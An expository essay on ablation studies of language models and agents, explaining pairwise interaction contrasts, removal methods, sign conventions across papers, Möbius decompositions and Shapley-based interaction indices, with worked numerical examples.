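# Pairwise interaction contrasts and pure interactions in ablation studies of model behaviour

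## Components, removal and single-removal effects

An ablation study removes a part of a system, runs the system again and compares its behaviour with and without the part. Allen Newell brought the word into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, borrowing it from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. Engineers build a program part by part, but they often cannot tell how much a part adds to overall performance until someone removes it. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which attributes a difference in outcome between two cases to the one circumstance in which they differ.

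Researchers ablate language models, their prompts, the software around them and their training recipes. Most published ablation tables report the effect of removing one part at a time. These results cannot show whether the loss from removing two parts together equals the sum of the two separate losses.

### What an experimenter can remove

A component is any part of a system that an experimenter can remove while keeping the rest. In a language model, the components are usually attention heads and MLP layers. Both are parts of the transformer, the standard neural network design for language models, which represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers and updates that list layer by layer. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) transforms the numbers at each token separately.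 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a channel shared by all heads and MLP layers. Each one reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back. Because the results add, the network still runs when a component is removed, but the removal changes the input to later components.

The experimenter chooses how finely to divide a model into components, and this choice can affect the results. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 individual MLP neurons. When they removed the heads and MLP layers that mattered for one task, accuracy on that task fell about as much as when they removed the set that mattered for a different task. When they removed neurons instead, accuracy on a task fell far more after removing that task's own set than after removing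 another task's set.

A component can be something outside the model, such as a passage of the prompt. In an example from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a question comes with a hint naming one of the answers, and the experimenter deletes the hint and checks whether the model's answer changes. An agent is a program in which a language model works through many steps and calls tools. Its components may be modules, such as a planner, a memory or a search tool, or entries in the record of a single run. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, divide such records into components such as system instructions, user messages, retrieved memories and actions. They treat a tool call and its result as one component because together they form a single exchange with the environment.

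The remaining kind of component is a training ingredient, such as a batch of examples, a type of supervision or a stage of training. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that research on input features, training data and internal components developed separately but used much the same techniques. One notation can cover all of them.

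### The outcome function and the single-removal effect

Let N be the set of all n components. For any subset S of N, the outcome function v(S) gives the measured behaviour when exactly the components in S are present. So v(N) is the score of the full system, v(N without i) is the score without component i, and v(∅) is the score with every listed component removed. Most studies measure very few of the 2ⁿ subsets, nearly always ones close to N. Some instead measure subsets with only a few components present. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied a small model of the GPT-2 design and found that eight components at a token position could be enough to produce a prediction with every other feed-forward unit and attention channel there set to zero. Eight random components were not enough for any of 115 predictions.

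The single-removal effect of component i is the loss from taking it out of the full system:

D_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive D_i means that removing the component lowers the outcome. Whether that is bad depends on what the outcome measures. Many studies use a rate, such as the share of tasks an agent completes or the share of prompts a model refuses. Others use a loss, which training reduces, so a harmful removal gives a negative D_i. For this reason, papers that use losses often subtract in the opposite order, and a reader comparing two papers has to check the order in each.

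Studies of model internals often measure a logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate next token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it over the plain logit or probability because some components raise the logits of both answers, and the subtraction cancels that shared increase. The review also lists the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after.

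The choice of outcome can determine whether a component appears to have any effect. *AblateCell* (2026) presents an agent that reproduces and then ablates published models of biological cells. Merging its separate planner and executor into one agent cut its task success rate from 88.9% to 65.4%, a D_i of 23.5 points. Removing the mechanism that gives each experiment its own copy of the code did not change the success rate, so D_i was zero. But the running time rose from 45.2 to 78.5 minutes, so D_i is −33.3 minutes when time is the outcome.

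D_i also depends on which other components are present. When an experimenter switches a pair of components i and j on and off, the other components present throughout form the context. In a full-system ablation, the context is every component in N except i and j. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a retrieval tool that helps only if a summariser compresses its output. Removing the tool from the full system estimates its contribution with the summariser in place, but doesn't show whether the tool would help on its own.

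### Forms of removal

"Without component i" sounds like a single operation. In practice it covers several, and they hold different things fixed.

Deleting text from a prompt leaves the model's weights and the remaining words unchanged, but it shortens the prompt and moves every later token to an earlier position. These changes alone can shift the model's answer, as can a later sentence that refers back to the deleted text. Jarmak warns that deleting an agent skill, a written procedure that an agent loads into its prompt, removes both guidance and context length. This is a confounded removal, meaning that it changes something else along with the component. Replacing the deleted text with filler of equal length would hold the length fixed, but the filler may have an effect of its own.

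Removing a component from a network means replacing its output with another value, because the next layer needs an input. Zero ablation, the simplest method, uses zeros, but zero has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may never have received such an input in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, which keeps the network closer to its normal operation. However, the average still carries information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes what varies across the set of prompts and preserves what is constant. For example, if every prompt is an English sentence about two people in a shop, mean-ablating a head preserves its contribution to handling English.

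Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the one it took on another input. The experimenter can choose that input to remove one piece of information and keep the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a prompt asking where the Colosseum is. Values from the same question about the Louvre remove the identity of the landmark but keep the language and the fact that the question concerns a place. Values from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt remove the original language but keep the landmark. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes random resampling over many inputs from mean ablation. Mean ablation inserts an average value once, whereas resampling inserts many different values and averages their effects. In a non-linear network, the two results can differ.

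Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value does damage. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers needed. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value carries information of its own, so that later layers process it as though the input had been different, or receive a combination that no training input produced. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that increases the model's loss least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. For the median head or MLP layer, the loss under their constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. On their account, most of the effect that the usual methods measured for a typical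 component was therefore an artefact of the replacement value.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed from Llama-3.1-8B the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 on a percentage scale under zero ablation and by 36.3 under mean ablation, with both standard deviations about 6. I do not think this refutes Li and Janson, because heads chosen for their large effect leave less room for artefacts than a median component does.

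Retraining is the only way to remove a training ingredient. The architecture, the other ingredients and the evaluation stay the same, but every weight may change. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. *Leave-one-out* attribution, which Zhang and colleagues trace back decades in statistics, requires training one model on all the data and another for each example left out. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which studies how training images act in combination, likewise requires a new model for every subset it evaluates. Results also vary between training runs. Oskin trained one design eight times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Five runs reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. With one training run per configuration, a gap of that size could be mistaken for the effect of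 a missing ingredient.

Some confounds apply to every form of removal. Removing any set of components reduces a network's capacity, so Li and Subramani compare each removal with that of a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6, with a standard deviation nearly as large. The removed component may also not have been in use. Jarmak describes a benchmark task on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so the agent effectively received the same treatment with or without the tool.

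### Why one removal at a time is not enough

Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and either can do the whole job. With both present, the system succeeds every time, so v(N) = 1. Removing only A leaves B to do the job, so the outcome is still 1 and D_A = 0. D_B = 0 for the same reason. A table of single removals would make both components look useless, even though removing both drops the outcome to 0.

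Heimersheim and Nanda discuss this structure as an OR gate, and note that real transformers contain something like it in backup heads, which take over when another head fails. A simpler example is a training set with two nearly identical images. Leaving out either one may change nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the other. *ProxySPEX* found such redundant groups in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small labelled images.

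Single removals are no easier to interpret when they all lower the score. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) trains agents with several kinds of supervision and reports a score of 45.9 on one benchmark setting for the complete recipe. Removing one component at a time gives scores from 41.3 to 44.5, and the paper concludes from these drops that the components are complementary. The drops show that each component helps when the others are present. They are equally consistent with components that contribute independently or partly duplicate one another, because no row gives a score with two kinds of supervision removed together.

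Jarmak is more accepting of one-at-a-time comparisons and holds that a sequence of them is usually enough to find the first unsupported attribution. This is a reasonable way to check claims with limited resources, but it does not justify discarding every component whose single-removal effect is zero. In the toy system, that rule would discard both A and B and leave nothing that works.

### Four configurations

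The remedy is to measure the pair in all four combinations of present and absent, with the context held fixed:

| | j present | j absent |
|---|---|---|
| **i present** | v(both) | v(only i) |
| **i absent** | v(only j) | v(neither) |

"Only i" means that i is present and j is not; the context stays in place in every cell. The form of removal must also stay the same, because if one cell replaced removed components with zeros and another with means, the cells would differ for reasons unrelated to the pair. For the toy system, the top row is 1 and 1, and the bottom row is 1 and 0. An ordinary ablation table already gives the values for the full system and the two single removals. It lacks v(neither), which can't be determined from the other three.

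Statisticians call this layout a 2×2 factorial experiment. John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert used factorial designs at the Rothamsted agricultural station in the nineteenth century. In 1926 Ronald Fisher criticized the common advice that an experimenter should test only one question at a time. He argued that factorial designs are more efficient, because every run provides information on every factor. He also pointed out that the effect of one factor may depend on the level of another, which an experimenter who varies them one at a time will miss.

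The statistician George Box liked to use ball bearings to illustrate how two changes can interact. Engineers at the manufacturer SKF wanted to test a cheaper cage, the part that holds the balls apart, and a colleague showed them how to vary two more features without adding runs. These were the heat treatment of the inner ring and the osculation of the outer ring, which is how closely its groove follows the curve of the ball. The cage made little difference. With neither of the other two features changed, the relative lifetime of a bearing was 18. Changing only the osculation raised it to 23, changing only the heat treatment raised it to 21, and changing both raised it to 106.

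An engineer who started from the old bearing and tried one change at a time would have seen gains of 5 and 3 and might have given up. An ablation study starts from the bearing with both changes and removes one at a time. It would have found single-removal effects of 83 for the heat treatment and 85 for the osculation. These add up to 168, although removing both changes has an effect of only 88.

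## The pairwise interaction contrast

In the bearing data, the sum of the two single-removal effects exceeds the effect of removing both changes by 80. This difference is the pairwise interaction contrast. It combines the four configurations of a pair, with the context held fixed:

contrast = v(both) − v(only i) − v(only j) + v(neither)

With heat treatment as i and osculation as j, the contrast is 106 − 21 − 23 + 18 = 80. A contrast of zero means the two effects add. Statisticians call any weighted sum of measurements a contrast if its weights sum to zero, as +1, −1, −1 and +1 do here. Raising all four measurements by the same amount therefore doesn't change the contrast. Swapping i and j doesn't change it either.

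### Three ways to read the number

Ablation tables list losses, so it helps to write the contrast in terms of losses. In the full system, v(both) is v(N), v(only j) is v(N without i), and v(only i) is v(N without j). Then:

D_i + D_j − D_ij = [v(N) − v(N without i)] + [v(N) − v(N without j)] − [v(N) − v(N without i and j)]

Subtracting the joint loss from the sum of the two separate losses cancels one v(N) and leaves the contrast. The contrast is positive when removing both components lowers v by less than the sum of the separate losses, and negative when it lowers v by more.

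The same four terms also show how far one component's effect depends on the other:

contrast = [v(both) − v(only j)] − [v(only i) − v(neither)]

The left bracket is the effect of i with j present, and the right bracket is the effect of i with j removed. In the bearings example, removing the new osculation reduces the effect of heat treatment from 83 to 3. The formula is symmetric, so removing the heat treatment also reduces the effect of osculation by 80. A negative contrast means that i has a larger effect when j is removed, as happens when i is a backup for j.

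The contrast is a discrete version of a mixed second derivative, which describes how an outcome's rate of change with respect to one quantity varies with another. The contrast measures how the effect of flipping one on/off switch depends on the setting of a second, so it is a difference between two differences.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, made the link to calculus exact for transformers. They paired a component with its bypass, meaning every signal that reaches later layers without passing through that component. Each of the two can take its value from a normal prompt or from an altered one, which gives four configurations. Their result is:

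contrast = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four configurations. If later layers respond linearly over that region, the contrast is zero, however important the component is. The contrast is also small when the replacement value is close to the original. For six attention heads in GPT-2 small, the size of the contrast grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the two values. The method of removal therefore affects how much interaction an experimenter finds.

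Which prompt the rest of the model runs on can change which heads look important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by their effect when the rest of the model ran on the normal prompt, and again when it ran on the altered prompt. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task whose altered prompts changed one word between singular and plural. The correlation was 0.513 on Greater-Than, a task about years whose altered prompts differed more, and it fell to 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL.

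### A measured example

In the Greater-Than task, a model is given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and predicts the next two digits, which should be greater than 32. In 2023 Michael Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit, a set of components that together produce it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later measured the contrasts among the model's first four MLP layers, MLP0 to MLP3.

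Their outcome was the mean logit of the year endings greater than the start year minus the mean logit of the remaining endings. They removed each MLP layer by mean ablation over prompts whose start year ended in 01. Over 1,000 prompts, removing MLP1 lowered the outcome by 0.374, removing MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107:

contrast = 0.374 + 0.517 − 1.107 = −0.216

The effect of MLP1 therefore rises from 0.374 to 0.590 when MLP2 is removed, and the effect of MLP2 rises from 0.517 to 0.733 when MLP1 is removed. Adding the losses from removing each one alone would understate the loss from removing both by about a fifth.

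The team measured all six pairs, and repeated the measurements with resample ablation, using the matching year-01 prompt. With signs converted to the convention above, the contrasts are:

| Pair | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | +0.286 | +0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | +0.391 | +0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | +0.361 | +0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | −0.216 | −0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | +0.039 | +0.057 |
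| MLP2 and MLP3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

Every contrast keeps its sign when the method changes, although the contrast between MLP2 and MLP3 shrinks by about a third. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.021 on either side of these values, and none includes zero.

Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLPs as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. In a pure chain, removing an earlier layer takes away part of a later layer's input, so the later layer contributes less and the contrast is positive. Four of the six pairs fit this description. The two negative contrasts both involve MLP2, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that its function overlaps with those of MLP1 and MLP3, so it partly compensates when either is missing.

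The numbers support the claim about compensation, since each layer matters more in the other's absence. They do not show which function the layers share, and Hanna and colleagues had performed no joint removals to check against. A contrast is also the net result of any opposing effects. In the original description, MLP3 takes input from MLP2, which on its own would raise their contrast. If that description is right, their overlap must outweigh this dependence.

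### Additive, AND, OR and exclusive-or pairs

Four idealised pairs help interpret the sign of a measured contrast. In each pair, the outcome ranges from 0 (failure) to 1 (success).

| Pair | v(both) | v(only i) | v(only j) | v(neither) | D_i + D_j | D_ij | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
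| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

An AND pair succeeds only when both components are present. Removing either one destroys the whole outcome, so adding the two single losses counts the same damage twice. The earlier toy system of A and B is an OR pair, in which either component is enough, so both single losses are zero and their sum misses the damage from removing both.

In an exclusive-or pair, the outcome is 1 only when exactly one component is present. Suppose a prompt contains two instructions, each telling the model to reverse its answer, and the outcome is 1 if the answer comes out reversed and 0 otherwise. With both instructions present, the reversals cancel and the outcome is 0. Deleting either instruction raises the outcome to 1, so each single-removal effect is 0 − 1 = −1.

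The OR and exclusive-or pairs both have negative contrasts, but only in the OR pair can one component substitute for the other. In the exclusive-or pair, each component cancels the other's effect. A contrast of −2 therefore doesn't indicate more redundancy than −1, and telling the two cases apart requires the single-removal effects. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, the contrast lies between −2 and +2. It reaches +2 when the system succeeds with both components or neither, and fails with just one.

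These values cannot be used to judge the size of a contrast measured on another scale. The contrast of −0.216 for MLP1 and MLP2 is in logits, so it does not mean that the pair is 21.6% of the way to being an OR.

### Opposite names for the same sign

An AND pair works only if both components are present, so it fails if either is missing. The same pair therefore looks like an OR when described in terms of missing components, and this change of description reverses the sign of the interaction.

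Papers about ablation often take the second view and subtract the single losses from the joint loss, which gives D_ij − D_i − D_j, the negative of the contrast. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which studies backup heads, defines second-order interactions this way. In one paper, Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the same sign as here for the interaction between a component and its bypass, but the opposite sign for the "cross-interaction" between two components. Changing the sign converts one convention to the other, but the verbal interpretations need more care.

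In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that emerge from collisions in an accelerator, as coming from either a top quark or lighter quarks and gluons. The model has 16 attention heads in four layers, and the outcome is its log-probability for "top" minus its log-probability for the alternative. Zero-ablating two first-layer heads, L0H1 and L0H2, together lowered the outcome by 0.732, while the losses from ablating each head alone added up to 2.244. The contrast is therefore +1.512. They call the pair redundant and explain that when one head is missing, the other partly compensates.

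Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, interpret the same sign the same way. They examined language models trained further on medical questions and looked for "anchor" neurons, whose finely tuned weights help to separate the right answer from its strongest competitor. In AlphaMed-8B, the loss was 5.557 from removing a set of attention heads, 2.071 from removing the anchor neurons and 5.822 from removing both. The single losses add up to 7.628, so the contrast is +1.806, which they call head–anchor redundancy.

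Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead take a joint loss below the sum as a sign of serial dependency, in which one component needs what another supplies. They infer overlapping function only when the joint loss is above the sum.

| Source | Quantity reported | Joint loss below the sum | Joint loss above the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | D_ij − D_i − D_j | Serial dependency | Overlapping function |
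| Gong and colleagues | D_ij − D_i − D_j | Effect shrinks after the other removal | Backup |
| Rai and Ganguly | D_ij − D_i − D_j | Redundancy | Not observed beyond 0.020 |
| Shreyas and colleagues | D_ij − D_i − D_j | Redundancy | Coupling |

All four teams report the same quantity for a pair, but "redundancy" in the jet and medical studies includes the cases that the Greater-Than study attributes to dependence.

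### Overlapping function and overlapping damage

"Overlap" can refer to what components do or to what their removal destroys. Two components overlap in function when each can do some of the other's work, as in the OR pair, and the contrast is then negative. Two removals overlap in damage when they destroy the same part of the outcome. The loss from each removal alone then includes the shared part, so the sum of the two losses counts it twice and the contrast is positive.

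Compensation, like overlapping function, makes the joint loss exceed the sum of the single losses, because it reduces the single losses without reducing the joint loss. Gong and colleagues give a clear case from GPT-2 small, where removing a group of primary heads together with their known backups did 1.9 times the summed damage of removing them separately. Rai and Ganguly's explanation therefore predicts the opposite of what they measured.

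The damage from removing two components can overlap when they form a chain. If the later component only processes what the earlier one supplies, removing either loses the same result. Damage can also overlap when scores have a floor, even if the components are unrelated. For example, guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question. Suppose a model scores 75%, and removing either of two unrelated components lowers its score by 30 points. If the losses were additive, removing both would bring the score down to 15%, but a model reduced to guessing still scores about 25%. The joint loss is therefore 50 points instead of 60, and the contrast is +10.

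These explanations can be checked against a simple limit. If removing a component never improves the outcome, the joint loss is at least the larger single loss, so the contrast cannot exceed the smaller single loss. Overlapping damage from a chain or a floor stays within that limit, but the jet result exceeds it. The sums that Rai and Ganguly report for different pairs imply single losses of about 1.51 for L0H1 and 0.73 for L0H2. The joint loss was 0.732, so the model did better with both heads removed than with only L0H1 removed.

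In all four pairs of heads that share a layer, the loss from removing both heads equals, within rounding, the loss from removing the weaker head alone. This looks more like an error in the procedure than a property of the model, such as L0H2 becoming harmful once L0H1 is removed. The pattern would arise if, for example, masking a second head in a layer undid the mask on the first. This is a conjecture from the published figures, and repeating the joint removals could settle it. Until then, +1.512 is weak evidence for any account of L0H1 and L0H2.

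Pairs of heads in different layers do not show this pattern, and a chain explains their contrasts well. Removing L0H1 and the second-layer head L1H3 together caused a drop of 2.570, while the drops from removing each alone sum to 3.011, so the contrast is +0.441. Rai and Ganguly attribute this to the rest of the circuit compensating for L0H1. But their own tests of information flow show that L0H1 is the main source of the signal and L1H3 is a relay that depends on it. L1H3 has less to pass on when L0H1 is removed, which is enough to produce a positive contrast.

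The medical result is within the limit, since 1.806 is below the smaller single loss of 2.071. Once the heads are removed, removing the anchor neurons adds only 0.265 to the loss. Either a chain or saturation could explain this. MLP neurons read a stream that attention heads have already written to, so the neurons may have lost their input. A floor seems less likely, because Shreyas and colleagues elsewhere equate a drop of 3.198 in this model's answer margin with 11.60% of the original, which puts the original near 27.6. If the head and anchor losses use the same scale, most of the margin remained after both removals. They caution that they measured the interaction once and did not estimate its variance. They declined to interpret the contrasts in the other five models, which were at most 0.36 in either direction.

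### How the context enters

So far, each contrast has come with one particular context. Changing the context can change the contrast, even its sign, and Möbius coefficients show why. They break an outcome function into parts that belong to single components, to pairs, to triples and so on. For a set T, the coefficient a(T) is the part of the outcome that appears only when all members of T are present:

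a(∅) = v(∅)

a(i) = v(i) − v(∅)

a(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

Here v(i) means the outcome with only component i present. In general, a(T) is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller sets inside T, so v(S) is the sum of a(T) over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself.

The formula for a(ij) is the contrast with every other component absent. To find the contrast in a larger context, replace each of its four outcomes with a sum of coefficients. A coefficient for a set that contains neither i nor j appears in all four sums, with signs +, −, − and +, and cancels. One for a set with i but not j appears in v(both) and v(only i), with opposite signs, and also cancels. The same holds for a set with j but not i. Only sets that contain both survive, and they occur once, in v(both). With the components in S as context, this gives:

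contrast in context S = sum of a({i, j} ∪ R) over every subset R of S

In the full system, the context is all the remaining components, so the contrast is the sum of a(T) over every set T that contains both i and j. This sum includes the pair's own coefficient and every higher-order term involving both components.

Three components are enough for the sign to flip. Suppose that A, B and C are checkers reviewing a correct answer. Each one approves it if present, and the system releases the answer on two approvals. The outcome is 1 for release and 0 otherwise. For the pair A and B:

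| Context | v(both) | v(only A) | v(only B) | v(neither) | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C absent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| C present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Without C, both A and B have to approve, so they form an AND pair, but with C present, one more approval is enough, so they form an OR pair. No checker can release an answer alone, so a(A), a(B) and a(C) are 0. Any two can release it together, so a(AB), a(AC) and a(BC) are each 1. These add up to 3, but the outcome with all three checkers is 1, so a(ABC) = 1 − 3 = −2. The contrast for A and B is therefore a(AB) = 1 without C and a(AB) + a(ABC) = 1 − 2 = −1 in the full system.

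The two values are equally correct. Ablating the complete system would give −1, and building the system up from nothing gives +1. A researcher makes an error only by measuring one and reporting it as the other.

Higher-order terms can also hide an interaction. Suppose the system succeeds if C is present or if A and B are both present. With C present, all four outcomes for A and B are 1, and the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. With C removed, A and B form an AND pair with a contrast of +1. The coefficients are a(AB) = 1 and a(ABC) = −1, which cancel in the full system. A contrast of zero in the full system shows only that A and B are additive while C is present.

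In a system of n components, the full-system contrast for a pair is the sum of 2ⁿ⁻² coefficients, one for each set that contains the pair. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the contrast for two of them has 2¹⁴² terms. Four measurements are enough to calculate the sum, but not the individual coefficients. Isolating a(ij) would require removing the other 142 heads, and a researcher may learn little about how the pair normally works from a model that damaged.

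Gong and colleagues use a similar expansion, but they start from the intact model and define coefficients over sets of removed components. These coefficients are easy to confuse with a(T). For checkers A and B, the coefficient over removed sets is D_AB − D_A − D_B = 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, and a(AB) is also +1. The first is positive because A and B can substitute for each other in the full system, and the second is positive because both are necessary when C is absent.

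Their expansion also covers the case where an experimenter removes a whole group of components and then tests one more. The change in that component's effect combines its interactions of every order with members of the group. With a group of three heads, the change combines three pairwise terms, three triple terms and one term for all four heads. A component's effect can therefore grow after the group is removed even if it has no pairwise interaction with any member.

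## How the contrast differs from Shapley-Taylor and other interaction indices

Each pair of the three checkers in the previous section has a contrast of −1 in the full system and +1 when the third checker is absent. An interaction index averages a pair's contrasts over many contexts instead of using the value from just one. Two such indices, the Shapley-Taylor index and the Shapley interaction index, extend the Shapley value, which similarly averages the effect of a single component.

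Δ(S) is the contrast of i and j when the context consists of exactly the components in S. Both indices are weighted averages of the values Δ(S). The full-system contrast is also a weighted average, with all the weight on the largest context. The choice of weights can change the size of the result and even its sign.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an ablation study the components are the players, and the winnings are v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference that the components make together. Imagine starting with every component removed and putting them back one at a time in random order. Each component gets credit for the change in the outcome when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all orderings:

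Shapley value of i = sum over S of [t!(n − 1 − t)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set that does not contain i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the components in S arrive before i. A checker changes the outcome only if it arrives second, because the first approval is not enough and the third is not needed. Each checker therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3. The single-removal effect D_i is the credit i receives when it arrives last, which happens in a fraction 1/n of the orderings, and it is 0 for each checker.

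*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the four conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The credits must add up to v(N) − v(∅). Interchangeable components must get equal credit, and a component that never changes the outcome must get none. If the outcome is a weighted sum of two others, each component's credit must be the same weighted sum of its credits for those two.

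Shapley values cannot show whether components interact. Three components that each independently add 1/3 to the outcome have the same Shapley values as the three checkers.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) extends the Shapley value to pairs and larger sets of components. The order of the index is the size of the largest set that gets its own term. At order 1 the index is the Shapley value, and at order 2 it has one term for each component and one for each pair.

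The term for a single component is v(i) − v(∅), the effect of adding i to an empty system. For a pair, take a random ordering and compute the contrast with the components that precede both i and j as the context. The pair's term is the average over all orderings. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that it equals

Shapley-Taylor index of i and j = (2/n) × sum over S of Δ(S)/C(n − 1, t)

where S runs over every subset of the other n − 2 components, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1.

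In the order A, B, C, nothing precedes A, so the contrasts of A with B and of A with C both use the empty context, and both are +1. A precedes both B and C, so the contrast of B with C uses A as the context and is −1. The third checker comes before both members of a given pair in two of the six orderings, so the index for every pair is (2/3)(+1) + (1/3)(−1) = 1/3.

The single terms are easy to mistake for the entries in an ablation table, which are single-removal effects. In the ball-bearing data, the new heat treatment and the new osculation have single terms of 3 and 5, their gains over the old bearing, but single-removal effects of 83 and 85. The pattern reverses for an OR pair, where each component has a single term of 1 but a single-removal effect of 0.

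### The five axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues show that their index is the only one that satisfies five axioms, three of which adapt Shapley's. Linearity means that the terms for a weighted sum of outcome functions are the same weighted sums of each function's terms. Symmetry means that relabelling the components only relabels the terms. Under the dummy axiom, a component that changes the outcome by the same amount in every context gets that amount as its single term, and every pair containing it gets zero.

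The fourth axiom, efficiency, requires all the single terms and pair terms to add up to v(N) − v(∅), so that the index accounts for the whole outcome once. For the checkers, the three single terms are 0 and the three pair terms are 1/3 each, which gives the required total of 1.

Efficiency holds in every ordering, before any averaging. A component's single term is its effect in an empty system, and its contrast with each earlier component is the change in that effect when the earlier component joins those before it. Adding the single term to all these contrasts gives the component's effect at the moment it arrives, and these effects sum over all components to v(N) − v(∅).

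Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced the fifth axiom, interaction distribution. It applies to an outcome that equals a constant c when every member of a set T is present, and 0 otherwise. They say such a function models "pure interaction", a phrase that also has other meanings. If T has two or more members, the axiom requires every single-component term in the order-2 index to be zero, so no component gets individual credit for a joint effect.

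Larger sets do affect the indices of pairs. If T has m members, c is divided equally among its m(m − 1)/2 pairs, by symmetry and efficiency. A pair's index therefore combines its own interaction with shares of every larger interaction that includes it, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. Raising the order of the index separates more of the larger interactions but adds terms.

These rules determine the index for any system. Every outcome function is a sum of functions of this kind, with the Möbius coefficients a(T) as their values, and by linearity the index can be computed for each one separately and added up. The pair index is then the sum of a(T) × 2/(m(m − 1)) over every set T that contains both i and j. The full-system contrast is the sum of the same coefficients without the factor 2/(m(m − 1)).

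The value of the axioms depends on the purpose. Efficiency is essential for dividing up a total, since otherwise some of it would be left out or counted twice. An engineer deciding whether to remove two components has no total to divide, so an index that breaks this axiom can be just as useful for that decision. Interaction distribution also favours the empty system as a starting point, because it defines a joint effect by what appears when components are added to that system.

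### How much each context counts

The random orderings make the weights easy to derive. Two components in a random order are equally likely to occupy any of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions. The context has t members when the earlier of the two is in position t + 1, which leaves n − 1 − t positions for the later one. Hence:

Shapley-Taylor weight on all contexts of size t = 2(n − 1 − t)/(n(n − 1))

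The closed formula gives the same result. There are C(n − 2, t) contexts of size t, each with weight 2/(n × C(n − 1, t)), so their total weight simplifies to the expression above. These totals sum to 1 over t from 0 to n − 2.

The Shapley interaction index predates Shapley-Taylor. Guillermo Owen proposed it for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999. It can also be described using random orderings, with i and j treated as one unit, shuffled with the other n − 2 components, and the components before that unit used as the context. The unit is equally likely to land in any of the n − 1 positions, so each context size has the same total weight, 1/(n − 1). A single context of size t has weight t!(n − 2 − t)!/(n − 1)!.

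With ten components, the weights for a selection of context sizes are:

| Other components present | Number of contexts | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction index | Full-system contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.156 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.067 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.111 | 1 |

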